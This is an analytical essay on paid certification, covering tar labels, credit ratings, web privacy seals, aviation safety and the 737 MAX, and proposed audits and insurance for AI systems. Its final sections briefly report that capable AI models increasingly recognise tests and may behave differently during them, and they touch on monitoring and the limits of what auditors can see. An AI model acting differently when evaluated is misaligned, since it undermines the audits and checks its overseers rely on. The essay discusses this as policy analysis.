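Neither change had a clear effect on how much Americans smoked. The major manufacturers' sales fell by about 3.1% a year from 2001 to 2008, before either change. They dropped by 9% in 2009, when Congress also sharply raised the federal cigarette tax. From 2010 to 2013, with the official endorsement and the labels gone, sales again fell by about 3.1% a year.

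## Credit ratings and web privacy seals: certificates paid for by the certified

A bank selling bonds could choose which agency rated them, and a website could choose whose privacy seal to display, whereas cigarette companies that advertised tar figures all had to use the same test. In both markets, the firm that wants the certificate pays the certifier, while the people who rely on the certificate pay nothing and have no say. Edelman, a Harvard economist who studied web seals, pointed out in 2006 that such a certifier earns a fee for each certificate and nothing for turning an applicant away. A strict certifier therefore loses income immediately, while the only penalty for leniency is a gradual loss of reputation.

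Choosing the certifier can inflate ratings even if every certifier is honest. Suppose that three agencies each have a 10% chance of mistakenly giving a bad bond the top rating. If their mistakes are independent, and the bank can ask all three for an opinion before it hires one, the chance that at least one of them approves is

1 − 0.9^3 ≈ 27%.

A bank can hire whichever of the three main rating agencies offers the most favorable rating, and buyers of its securities never learn what the other two thought. This practice, called ratings shopping, also gives agencies a reason to be less honest. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crash of 2008, found that pressure from paying clients and a "relentless drive for market share" contributed to the failures at Moody's, one of the three.

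Certificates can also attract the wrong applicants. A dishonest shop may gain a great deal from a seal, while a famous one gains little because customers already trust it. This is adverse selection, as when people who expect to fall ill are the most eager to buy health insurance. In a market for lemons, where buyers can't judge quality before they buy, a certificate can help only if the certifier can tell good sellers from bad ones.

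### How risky mortgages became triple-A bonds

A credit rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay. By 2010, Moody's gave its highest grade, triple-A, to only four American corporations. But before the crash, Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch gave triple-A ratings to tens of thousands of bonds backed by home loans, including subprime loans to people with poor credit records.

Banks created these bonds by pooling loans and dividing the pool into slices that bear losses in order. Suppose a bank puts $100 million of mortgages in a pool. The bottom slice bears the first $5 million of losses, a slice rated BBB bears the next $3 million, and other slices bear the next $12 million. The top slice, worth $80 million, loses money only if the pool loses more than 20% of its value.

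If each loan has a 10% chance of default, and each default loses half the loan, the pool should lose about 5%. More than 40% of the borrowers would have to default before the top slice lost anything. In a large pool, that is practically impossible if borrowers default independently, but much more likely if house prices fall everywhere at once.

Slicing makes the top bonds safer than the loans behind them by making holders of the lower bonds bear losses first. The loans are as risky as before, so the break-even growth for the mortgages as a whole is zero.

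The lower slices were harder to sell, so banks pooled BBB slices from many deals into collateralized debt obligations, or CDOs, and sliced them again. The agencies rated most of the result triple-A. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, CDOs transformed the mortgage market by creating new demand for the lower slices.

In the example above, the BBB slice loses nothing if the pool loses 5% and everything if the pool loses 8%. If every pool loses 8%, a CDO made of such slices loses everything, including its own triple-A slice, while the triple-A slices of the original pools lose nothing.

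### What the rating did for sales

Many pension funds and money-market funds could buy only top-rated bonds, and banks could hold less capital against them. The triple-A label therefore opened the mortgage market to some of the world's most cautious investors. Other buyers used it as a substitute for their own checks, which is a form of risk compensation. James Cayne, who had run the investment bank Bear Stearns, told the Commission that nobody there was equipped to judge whether one bank's bonds were better than another's with the same rating. According to Brookings' *Credit Rating Agencies in the Crosshairs*, another witness said traders had signed contracts "without the usual margins", meaning the collateral they normally demanded, "because they had the triple-A".

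Moody's gave its triple-A rating to 42,625 mortgage-backed securities from 2000 to 2007, according to a statement at a Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission hearing quoted in HuffPost's *FCIC Testimony*. In 2006 it gave the rating to 9,029, more than 30 every working day. The 2006 securities were worth $869 billion, and 83% of them later lost the rating. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that the three agencies' combined revenue rose from under $3 billion in 2002 to over $6 billion in 2007, mostly from rating complex products.

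Rapid growth in the number of deals probably made the ratings worse. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, found that the agencies had struggled to keep up from 2002 onwards, according to *SEC hits out at agencies over RMBS*. In the first two weeks of July 2007, when the market was already weakening, they issued investment-grade ratings on more than 2,000 mortgage bonds and CDOs, the Center for Public Integrity reports.

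The loans also got worse. Lenders planned to sell the mortgages, so they had less reason to check whether borrowers could repay. The risk per dollar lent therefore rose along with the amount of lending, while the rating on the resulting bonds stayed the same.

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that the crisis "could not have happened without the rating agencies". The market plausibly did require ratings, but that doesn't mean they caused all of its growth. The Commission also describes low interest rates and foreign investors looking for something almost as safe as US government debt with a slightly higher return. Without the ratings, much of that money would presumably have gone into government debt or into mortgage bonds guaranteed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which had implicit government backing. Those guaranteed bonds essentially kept their value through the crisis,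 although taxpayers had to support both companies. Unlike a Waymo ride, which usually replaces something more dangerous, the new bonds replaced safer investments for these investors.

### When investors overlook a rare slump

*Neglected Risks, Financial Innovation, and Financial Fragility* (Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny, 2010) models investors who want safe cash flows and overlook certain unlikely risks. Banks cater to them with securities that are exposed to those risks, and they issue too many because the securities look safe.

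In a hypothetical example, a bond repays $100 in normal times and $70 in a housing slump, which has a 2% chance of happening, so it repays $99.40 on average. Investors who insist on certainty would pay only $70 if they considered the slump, which is too little to cover the cost of the loans. Banks could then sell only to bolder investors, who have $50 billion between them. If the cautious investors overlooked the slump, they would pay $100, and banks would issue $300 billion of bonds.

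Each bond carries the same risk in both cases, but a slump costs bondholders $15 billion if they remembered it could happen and $90 billion if they forgot.

The damage can also begin before any borrower misses a payment. Suppose bad news reminds everyone that slumps happen, and cautious holders now value their bonds at $70, while bolder investors would still pay about $99. If only $50 billion of bonds existed, the bolder investors could buy them all and the price would hardly move. With $300 billion, cautious holders have to keep most of them, so the price drops to around $70 and their market value falls by about $90 billion. Gennaioli and colleagues therefore argue that the sheer volume of new securities makes markets fragile, even if nobody borrowed to buy them.

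### How much the triple-A bonds lost

*Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008* (Ospina and Uhlig, 2018) is the main challenge to this account of the ratings. It tracks payments on more than 143,000 mortgage securities, nearly all without government backing. Those rated triple-A had lost an average of only 2.3% by the end of 2013, and subprime triple-A securities did particularly well. Depending on the assumptions, triple-A securities returned 2.44% to 3.31% a year, compared with a yield of 3% to 4% on ten-year government bonds in 2008. Losses across all ratings came to less than $350 billion, under 2.5% of US national income.

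The 2.3% average is compatible with the 83% downgrade figure because the two measure different things. A downgrade means the agency now thinks a loss is more likely, but the bond may still repay in full. The 83% also covers only bonds from 2006, while the 2.3% average includes many older and better ones. Ospina and Uhlig accept that the losses were far larger than a triple-A rating should allow. They also leave out CDOs, for which they note general agreement that losses were large and that the agencies may have misjudged the risk.

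So the original triple-A ratings were partly unfounded, and those on CDOs were much worse. But the final losses are a poor measure of the harm. Ospina and Uhlig cite research finding that, during the crisis, insuring triple-A subprime bonds cost more than any reasonable forecast of defaults could explain. That fits the model, in which prices collapse because too many cautious investors own the same asset. According to the Commission, the losses were also concentrated in a few very large institutions, many of which had borrowed heavily.

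Much of the harm fell on people who had never bought a mortgage bond. By the time the Commission reported, about four million families had lost their homes to foreclosure, and more than 26 million Americans were out of work, unable to find full-time work or no longer looking. It is impossible to say how much of this harm would have happened with honest ratings, because the housing boom had several other causes.

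### Reforms that left the payment alone

The US government responded mainly by supervising the agencies more closely. The SEC must now examine them every year and publish its main findings, and it released its latest staff report in April 2026 (SEC, *Office of Credit Ratings Reports and Studies*). The 2013 report, summarised by Carrier Management (2013), found that one large agency and five smaller ones had not followed their own rating methods, and that four of the smaller ones had not kept their analysts separate from their sales staff. But the SEC did not name any of them, so investors could not use the findings to decide whose ratings to trust.

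According to the Justice Department, Moody's later paid nearly $864 million to settle allegations about its ratings of mortgage bonds and CDOs. A penalty that large gives an agency some reason to avoid lenient ratings, although this one came long after Moody's had collected its fees.

Issuers still pay for their own ratings. The Dodd-Frank Act, the main US financial reform after the crash, did little to change this, according to Banker & Tradesman. A Senate panel wanted the SEC to rank agencies by the accuracy of their ratings, which would have given strict agencies something to advertise. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat has tested what happens when inspected firms no longer choose and pay their auditors, but the American reforms, such as the SEC's Rule 17g-5, mostly tried to manage that conflict of interest. GlobalCapital's *SEC ratings watchdog floats reassessing rule 17g-5*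 reports that an official has hinted at reviewing how well the rule works.

The old worry has also reappeared in the market for private loans with confidential ratings. Insurance companies increasingly hold these loans, and had about $350 billion of them at the end of 2023. The association of US state insurance regulators compared the ratings with its own assessments and found that those from smaller agencies were notably higher on average. According to press coverage reproduced by ESMA, the European Union's financial markets regulator, Kroll, one of the smaller agencies, called the research "statistically unsound" and accused its larger rival Fitch of promoting it to win business. Ratings shopping would explain the difference, but it could also mean that the smaller agencies rate different loans or that the regulators are too strict.

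### The seal that bad websites were more likely to have

TRUSTe sold privacy seals to websites for up to $7,999 a year, and Microsoft and eBay displayed them. In 1999 the FTC endorsed private seals as an alternative to comprehensive regulation of online privacy, so without TRUSTe there might have been a law instead.

Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, tested whether sites with seals were more trustworthy. He used traffic data from a large US internet provider to select about half a million of the most popular websites, then compared the membership lists of TRUSTe and a rival, BBBOnLine, with safety ratings from the company SiteAdvisor. SiteAdvisor's software gave each site a unique email address and counted the messages sent to it. It also installed each site's downloadable programs on a separate virtual computer and scanned for spyware. Edelman disclosed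 that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

| Group | Sites | Untrustworthy sites | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| No TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| No BBBOnLine privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

A seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites are more likely than untrustworthy ones to have it. TRUSTe's seal was more common among untrustworthy sites. About 3.8 in every 1,000 of them had it, compared with about 1.7 in every 1,000 trustworthy sites. A site with the seal was more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as the average site.

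Complex sites have more ways to fail an automated test, and they may also be more likely to want a seal. Edelman therefore repeated the comparison using only sites with downloads or sign-up forms. The gap was smaller but still statistically significant.

One of the certified sites he named, Maxmoolah, offered "free" gifts to people who completed a series of partner offers. Giving it a single email address led to 485 messages a week. TRUSTe's rules set no limit on the number of emails and did not cover software downloads, so a site could follow every rule and still fill users' inboxes or offer them spyware. As with the tar figures, the certificate measured something narrower than people assumed. TRUSTe told users in its own terms and conditions not to rely on its certifications.

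TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of the study, saying that SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy and tended to rate sites too harshly. On average, TRUSTe turned down 12% of applicants and required every successful one to change something before certifying it. Edelman had named and criticised four sites as TRUSTe-certified. TRUSTe said that two of them had left the programme and that one had never been certified but was on the list of certified sites by mistake.

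Edelman compared different sites, so his results can't show whether getting a seal made a particular site better or worse. A seal could improve every site that earned it and still mislead users if the sites that applied were bad enough to begin with. But TRUSTe's enforcement was weak. Edelman found that it had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and had not concluded that any required a member to change its practices. It had revoked only two certificates in ten years.

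### Why a bad seal can last

Hundreds of firms renewed their seals year after year, although if a seal is worthless, users should eventually ignore it and sites should stop paying for it. Edelman suggests that some users never learn, while others learn slowly from the sites they have already seen. A certifier that starts with reputable members can then sell seals to worse sites, which benefit from the earlier members' reputation.

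TRUSTe's history fits this. None of its 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's later ratings, but the untrustworthy share rose to 1.8% of 1,467 members in January 2000 and 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. But Edelman had to judge past members by their recent behaviour. If dishonest sites from the 1990s had since shut down, the early membership would look more trustworthy than it was, so the real decline in trustworthiness may have been smaller.

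Some evidence suggests that the seals increased trade. TRUSTe advertised that one client, Realty Tracker, reported more registrations after displaying its seal. TRUSTe was promoting its own product, but Edelman also cites research showing that merchants on price-comparison sites could charge more without losing customers if they had seals. If TRUSTe's seal had the same effect, it was drawing people to sites that were, as a group, riskier than average.

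In November 2014, the FTC charged TRUSTe with deceiving the public about its checks. TRUSTe had promised to recertify each company every year, but from 2006 to January 2013 it failed to do so more than 1,000 times. The FTC also objected that some clients' privacy policies still described TRUSTe as a non-profit, though it had become a for-profit company in 2008. TRUSTe settled for $200,000 and agreed not to misrepresent its certification process.

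*FTC Penalizes TRUSTe* (2014) reports TRUSTe's reply that the missed reviews were under 10% of those due and involved clients on multiyear contracts, most of whom it reviewed every other year. The FTC did not claim that these clients had broken the privacy rules. But the payment came to no more than $200 per missed review, which is small compared with the fees TRUSTe could charge. The FTC, which had recommended private seals in 1999, was now policing one of them.

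### A stricter seal that stayed small

BBBOnLine, run by the Better Business Bureau, also charged the sites it certified, up to $7,000 a year, but its members did better than average on SiteAdvisor's tests. Only three of the 287 failed, compared with about seven expected if they had been no safer than other sites. A result that good would happen by chance about 7% of the time, so the evidence for the seal is encouraging but weak. Edelman writes that the advantage persisted among sites with downloads or sign-up forms, but his published estimate for that group is negative, so either the text or the table is probably wrong.

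Both certifiers took money from the sites they judged, so payment alone can't explain the difference between them. TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants said about themselves. BBBOnLine had about three dozen rules on privacy policies and site practices, and it required each applicant to belong to a local Better Business Bureau and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. The local bureaus were close enough to know the businesses, and the organisation's tradition of self-regulation may have made it less eager for fees.

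This care limited the seal's spread. Applicants faced a backlog and slow approval, and BBBOnLine reported issuing only 631 privacy certificates in all. The bureau also had a seal for general reliability, with some 50,000 members, whom it checked less thoroughly. Edelman found these members somewhat less trustworthy than those with the privacy seal. The bureau eventually closed the privacy seal to new applicants, apparently because so few sites had joined.

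## Airlines: traffic grew and deaths fell

Airline passengers depend on certificates at least as much as bond investors or web shoppers do, since hardly any of them could inspect an aircraft. Their trust has mostly been justified. Airlines carried about 310 million passengers in 1970 and nearly 5 billion in 2025, yet far fewer people died in crashes in 2025 than in a typical year of the 1970s.

### Deaths by decade

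In 2024, Arnold Barnett of MIT and Jan Reig Torra estimated a passenger's risk of dying from an accident or deliberate attack each time they boarded a commercial flight. According to MIT News' *Study*, this risk has roughly halved every decade since the late 1960s. Multiplying Barnett and Reig Torra's rates by the passenger numbers in IndexMundi's *World* gives an approximate death toll.

| Period | Passengers | Risk of death per boarding | Implied deaths |
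|---|---|---|---|
| 1968–77 | about 3.8 billion | 1 in 350,000 | about 11,000 |
| 1978–87 | 7.1 billion | 1 in 750,000 | 9,500 |
| 1988–97 | 11.8 billion | 1 in 1.3 million | 9,100 |
| 1998–2007 | 17.8 billion | 1 in 2.7 million | 6,600 |
| 2008–17 | 30.2 billion | 1 in 7.9 million | 3,800 |

The first row includes estimates of traffic for three years with no data.

At first, safety improved only slightly faster than traffic grew. Between 1978–87 and 1988–97 the risk fell by 42%, so the break-even traffic growth was 73%. Passenger numbers grew by 65%, and total deaths fell by only about 5%. Over the next two decades the risk fell by 84%. Traffic multiplied by 2.6, well short of the sixfold increase that would have cancelled the improvement.

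Direct counts of deaths show the same trend. Paul Hayes, safety director at the aviation data company Cirium, reports that crashes typically killed about 1,000 passengers a year before 2000, 680 in the 2000s, 304 in the 2010s and 137 from 2020 to 2024. Fewer people flew during the pandemic, which covered part of that last period, but the death rate per passenger also halved.

ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, counted 387 deaths on scheduled flights in 2025, up from 296 in 2024. The 2023 figure was 72 (ICAO, 2025). One of the four fatal accidents in 2025 killed 260 people. In 2025 there was one death per 13 million passengers, about the same as Barnett's rate for 2018–22. Learmount's *Forty-five years of airline safety analysis* finds that the annual figures have stayed fairly constant for a decade, close to their best level ever. One crash can double a year's total, so it is hard to tell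 whether progress has stalled. If it has, deaths will rise again as traffic grows.

### What would have happened without the safety gains

Fewer people would have flown if flying had stayed dangerous, so the fall in deaths over time does not prove that safer flying saved lives overall. At the 1968–77 risk, about 135 million passengers a year would produce 387 deaths, so safer flying increased deaths only if traffic would otherwise have shrunk below that number. Airlines were already carrying more than twice as many passengers in 1970, at about that risk.

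Assurance is only part of the reason flying became safer. Barnett suggests that extensive training, the work of regulators and investigators, and technology such as collision-avoidance systems all contributed, and Learmount emphasises better-engineered aircraft and engines. Suppose that engineering alone would have made flying about six times safer since the 1970s, and that assurance made it another six times safer. Without assurance, the risk of death today would be about 1 in 2 million, and fewer people would die than do now only if fewer than about 830 million flew each year. More than a billion a year flew in the 1990s, when the risk was higher than 1 in 2 million. The conclusion holds even if assurance achieved much less than its supporters think.

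In aviation's early decades, by contrast, safer aircraft led to more crashes because more people were willing to fly. Airliner crashes peaked at 99 in 1948, and deaths at 2,373 in 1972, according to Flight Safety Australia's *The year of flying dangerously*. By Learmount's count, deaths peaked in 1985 instead.

### A target that allowed for growth

By the mid-1990s the US accident rate had been low but flat for two decades. In 1996, soon after a Trans World Airlines jet exploded off Long Island and killed all 230 people aboard, President Clinton set up the White House Commission on Aviation Safety and Security under Vice President Al Gore. Its *Final Report to President Clinton* (1997) warned that the number of accidents would rise with traffic unless the rate fell. Boeing had projected that by 2015 an airliner would crash somewhere in the world almost every week. GAO, which audits the government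 for Congress, later estimated that fatal accidents in US commercial aviation could rise to nine a year by 2007.

The commission called for an 80% cut in the fatal accident rate within ten years. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, expected passenger numbers to grow by about 60% by 2007, from just over 500 million to more than 800 million. If flights also grew by 60%, a 37.5% cut in the rate would have kept the number of fatal accidents constant, and an 80% cut would have reduced that number by about two-thirds.

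Airlines, manufacturers, unions and government agencies formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team to meet the target. The team began with the types of accident that killed the most people, including those in which pilots fly a working aircraft into the ground. For that type, analysts reconstructed the sequence of events in ten well-documented crashes and listed 106 changes that might have prevented them. A second group discarded the changes that were impractical or had little effect. According to AeroSafety World (2007), the team expected its programme to cost $540 million over 13 years and to save more than $670 million a year in accident costs.

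Whether it met the target depends on the measure.

| Measure | Reported fall |
|---|---|
| US fatal accidents per departure, 1997 to 2007 | about 65% |
| Estimated effect of the team's safety projects by 2007 | 73% |
| US fatality risk, 1998 to 2008 | 83% |

The first figure, from the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2007), is closest to what the commission asked for, but it may overstate the fall, since the two accident rates in the article imply a drop of less than 60%. The second is a calculation of how much risk the projects should have removed. The third comes from the FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018) and measures deaths, which depend on how many people happen to be aboard the aircraft that crash. FlightGlobal used the third figure to report that the industry had beaten its goal "with margin", but on the original measure the industry fell somewhat short.

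The accident rate still fell faster than traffic grew. The head of the Flight Safety Foundation calculated that at the 1996 rate there would have been 30 major accidents worldwide in 2006, and there were 11. Accidents never reached the one a week that Boeing had projected. Hayes counted an average of 8.6 accidents a year that killed passengers in the 2010s.

### What happens after approval

Before an airliner can carry passengers, regulators must certify the design of its model, the factory that built it, the aircraft itself and the airline that flies it.

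The other parts of the system mostly act after approval. Airlines have to report accidents and certain faults. Independent investigators, such as the US National Transportation Safety Board, publish their findings and can criticise the regulator as well as the airline. Regulators can order repairs to every aircraft of a model, ground them all, or revoke an airline's certificate. Under an international treaty, an airline must pay proven damages of up to about $200,000 for each passenger killed, whoever was at fault. It must also pay any proven damages above that amount unless it can show it was not negligent.

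Regulators also want to hear about mistakes that hurt nobody, but people will hide them if reporting could get them fired. The Gore commission wanted legal protection for anyone who volunteered safety information. In 2017 an airline crew landed on a taxiway by mistake and reported it to the FAA. A flooded electrical box had put out the runway lights, so only the taxiway was lit. The report led to a quick repair before another crew could make the same mistake. The protection does not cover reckless or deliberate violations.

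Airlines can find problems even when no one reports them. US Airways analysed recordings from hundreds of safe flights and discovered that many of its aircraft were approaching Charlotte, North Carolina, too fast and too steeply. The FAA changed the approach. Other data showed that terrain warnings were sounding when there was no danger, and that pilots were starting to ignore them. The industry adjusted the warning system, and reports of false alarms fell. A test before approval could have shown that the system worked without revealing how pilots would respond to it.

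Differences between countries suggest how much this later work matters. In the countries with the weakest safety records, the death rate per boarding in 2018–22 was 36.5 times that of the leading group, although airlines everywhere fly many of the same Boeing and Airbus models. Poorer airports and older aircraft may explain some of the gap. But in ICAO's audits, governments are weakest at resolving known safety issues, keeping enough qualified staff and continuing to inspect airlines, mostly jobs that come after approval. AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025* adds that the airlines' trade association is concerned about late accident investigations, which delay safety lessons.

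Even good data don't help if nobody acts on them. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators then found 85 occasions in just over three years when a helicopter and an airliner near the airport had passed within 1,500 feet of each other horizontally and 200 feet vertically.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA has long let manufacturers' employees do some certification work on its behalf, because it lacks the staff to check everything itself. The Gore commission wanted the FAA to concentrate on the riskiest companies and leave "mature" ones to manage "without unproductive FAA involvement", and Boeing seemed as mature as any company.

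For the 737 MAX, the FAA delegated most of the certification work to Boeing, eventually including the approval of new flight-control software called MCAS. The software could push the aircraft's nose down based on readings from a single sensor. Boeing made it more powerful during development without fully informing the FAA staff who decided what pilots needed to learn, and the pilots' manual did not describe it. This helped Boeing sell the MAX as an aircraft that existing 737 pilots could fly without simulator training, which made it cheaper for airlines to adopt. The certificate gave less assurance of safety than it appeared to, and it exposed more people to the aircraft's risks.

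On 29 October 2018, 17 months after the model entered service, a faulty sensor reading set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. The plane crashed, killing all 189 people aboard. The FAA told airlines how pilots should respond. It estimated that the MAX fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nothing changed, but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. On 10 March 2019, the same fault brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight, killing 157 people. Regulators around the world grounded the fleet within days, with the FAA among the last, and the MAX did not return to service in the United States until late 2020.

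The 737 MAX was grounded only after its second crash, although the evidence needed to ground it was available after the first. The delay led to 157 deaths, more than half of the 283 airliner deaths that Creedy (2020) reports for 2019 in *2019 still one of aviation's safest years despite 737 MAX*. As the title implies, even this failure did not reverse the long fall in deaths. The 737 MAX had been making only about 1% of the world's flights, and grounding it limited the damage.

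In December 2020, Congress required manufacturers to tell the FAA more about safety-critical systems, required the FAA to approve the individual employees who do delegated work, and set penalties for managers who put improper pressure on those employees. In January 2021, Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve a criminal charge that it had conspired to defraud the FAA.

These reforms mainly addressed design, but the next serious fault was in manufacturing. In January 2024 a panel blew off a nearly new MAX in flight because workers had left out the bolts meant to hold it in place. Nobody died. This time the FAA grounded 171 aircraft the next day, and it soon capped Boeing's production of the MAX at 38 a month. It raised the cap to 42 in October 2025, after reviewing the company's production lines. The cap tied growth in exposure to evidence about safety, and regulators could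 try the same approach with AI. The FAA has since begun to delegate again. In September 2025 it let Boeing resume issuing some final certificates for individual aircraft, a task the agency had taken over in 2019.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

A plane crash is hard to miss or deny. Investigators can usually establish which aircraft failed and why, and the flight recorders often survive. Aviation has done less well with harm that is harder to detect and trace. Barnett and Reig Torra estimate that the spread of Covid-19 on aircraft led to about 4,760 deaths worldwide between March 2020 and December 2022. At Hayes's average rate, crashes killed about 400 passengers over the same period. In the United States, most of the Covid victims had not been on the flight but caught the virus from someone who had. Accident statistics do not include the Covid deaths. AI-assisted fraud and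 cyberattacks may be just as hard to trace.

Pilots also share the danger with their passengers. Passengers can avoid an airline that frightens them, which gives airlines a strong commercial reason to be careful. That reason is missing when an AI system harms people who never chose to use it.

The practice of grounding aircraft carries over to AI better. Every copy of a model has the same flaws, much as every MAX had the same software. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it from everyone at once, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, but nobody can recall a model whose weights are already on thousands of private machines.

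The aviation industry also had time to learn. The fault in the MAX took 17 months to cause a crash, and the aircraft was meant to stay in production for decades, so the repair will protect passengers for a long time. Anthropic replaced Fable 5 with Fable 5.2 in five months. At that pace, if a flaw took 17 months to appear, most customers would already have moved to newer models, and investigators would have to work out whether those models shared it.

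## AI audits, certificates and insurance as aids to adoption

Aviation took decades to develop the checks that justified passengers' trust. Governments and companies want auditors, certificates and insurance for AI much sooner, and one reason they give is that people will use AI more once these exist.

The UK government is especially open about promoting AI assurance as a way to increase adoption. In its September 2025 roadmap, it argues that measuring and communicating the trustworthiness of AI systems will raise confidence in them, which will lead to adoption and economic growth. In the foreword, the AI minister Feryal Clark hoped that a world-leading assurance industry would help make Britain "the most attractive home for businesses seeking to adopt AI".

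The government counted 524 companies in the British AI assurance market, which employed about 12,500 people and added £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. If Britain removes the barriers to AI adoption, the government thinks the market could pass £18.8 billion by 2035, which implies growth of about 30% a year. On this view, assurance makes people more willing to use AI, and wider use of AI creates more demand for assurance. The forecast estimates the size of the assurance industry, but not how much AI use the industry would cause or how much harm it would prevent.

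The roadmap says the quality of what these companies sell is "currently unclear". None of the existing certificates of competence in AI assurance is issued by an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation body. The roadmap also cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use measurements that could lead to harm.

The government considered certifying the people who do assurance, certifying their methods, or accrediting their firms. It chose to start with the people and planned a consortium to write a voluntary code of ethics and a list of the skills assurers need. It thought certifying methods was premature, partly because a certificate might imply agreement on best practice where none exists. It also promised £11 million for new assurance techniques, with the first round of applications due in spring 2026, and said it might use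 some of the money to pilot these techniques in its AI Adoption Hubs. Certifying AI products was outside the roadmap's scope, so a hospital might use the scheme to check that an auditor is qualified, but not that a particular system is safe.

### The case for audits

Brundage and colleagues propose audits that would give outside experts access to confidential information. The audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. They would examine the whole company, including systems it uses only internally.

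Supporters think audits could reduce harm even if no developer improved its system, because buyers could switch to safer ones. Suppose two systems each have half the market, and one causes 10 injuries per million uses and the other 2. The average is 6. If an audit raises the safer system's share to 80%, the average falls to 3.6. Total use would have to grow by 67% to cancel that 40% cut. Auditors may also find flaws before they hurt many people, especially if a major update or a serious incident triggers a new review.

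Better information would also help insurers tell safe customers from dangerous ones and charge the safe ones less, which rewards safety. *Insuring the Fallback* (Bauer, 2026) reports that insurers began adding exclusions for generative AI to general business liability policies in January 2026, while others started selling dedicated AI cover with limits in the tens of millions. Brundage and colleagues want governments to quickly settle insurers' outstanding questions about exclusions, and to require AI companies that sell to the state to carry explicit cover for AI risks.

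Much of the adoption that supporters hope for is in work where mistakes do more damage. Suppose a hospital uses an AI system a million times a year to summarise meetings, and one use in 100,000 causes harm. After an audit, the developer halves that rate, and the hospital trusts the system to read 100,000 medical scans a year as well, where one reading in 10,000 causes harm. Use has grown by only 10%, but the system now causes 15 harms a year instead of 10. Total harm still falls if doctors working without AI would have made 20 harmful mistakes on the same scans.

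### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments signed by six American AI companies. "Super intelligence" is his preferred name for AI of any kind (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The companies promised to monitor risks, set up internal controls, bring in outside auditors or evaluators, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, stressed the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended. It also reported that the White House was considering making the commitments binding.

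The Accord had no deadlines until the White House announced them on 3 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

| Deadline | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| End of December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| End of December 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for introducing technical safety controls |
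| End of January 2027 | Adopt its own minimum standards for the controls |
| End of January 2027 | Try to have an independent committee of its board meet to check compliance |

The auditors have no deadline for finishing, and the deadline for hiring them falls a month before the standards for the controls are due. Because those standards are internal, a company could make its audit easier by setting low ones. Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should be able to choose their own criteria and not just confirm that a company meets the ones it picked.

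Under the Accord, the companies will choose their own auditors. Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the Accord does not define who is qualified to do the work, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could keep its promise by hiring either a rigorous auditor or the firm that helped design its controls. Customers might also mistake a favourable report on a narrow question for an endorsement of the whole system. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would presumably gain from the minimum qualifications she recommends.

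*Frontier AI Auditing* has some authors with a similar interest, including staff of the AI Underwriting Company, the product-testing firm UL Solutions, and groups that evaluate AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research. But the paper proposes rules that would constrain auditors as well as developers. These include standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods before people move between auditing and the AI industry. It also calls for urgent work on alternatives to having the audited company pay, the arrangement that caused trouble with credit ratings and privacy seals.

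An auditor's access limits what an audit can establish. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, their near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more confidential information and examine more of the company. The third and fourth are not yet feasible, and only at the fourth could an auditor rule out serious deception by the company. METR thought less of Anthropic's monitoring after seeing examples that the company had withheld from the public. British assurers also struggle to get information from clients who fear exposing trade secrets. One possible solution is a secure environment in which auditors can test a system without taking anything away. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted this with Anthropic and the organisation OpenMined.

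Audits also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, as developers adjust a model or people find new uses for it. They want findings to expire automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. Avani Desai praises a new service, from the AI Underwriting Company and the American accountants' professional body AICPA, that includes retesting AI agents every quarter. Even if those tests caught every flaw, a flaw that appeared at a random time would go undetected for an average of six and a half weeks. Another problem, according to Papakonstantinou and colleagues, is that capable models are getting better at recognising tests and may behave differently during them.

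### Evidence on use and checking

Papakonstantinou and colleagues rely on surveys to link trust to adoption. In a 2025 Pew survey, 59% of Americans and 55% of AI experts had little or no faith that companies would handle AI responsibly. Fewer than half of respondents to a global survey said they trusted AI systems. The paper also cites surveys by Bain and IBM, which both sell advice on AI, as evidence that firms investing in responsible AI can adopt the technology faster.

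These surveys don't show that assurance causes adoption. Firms that plan to use a lot of AI have more reason to spend money on governing it, so the plans may lead to the spending. Distrust also doesn't stop people from using AI, since more than a billion already do. A certificate might therefore make little difference to the use of free chatbots, but it could matter much more to a bank or hospital that has to justify its choice of supplier.

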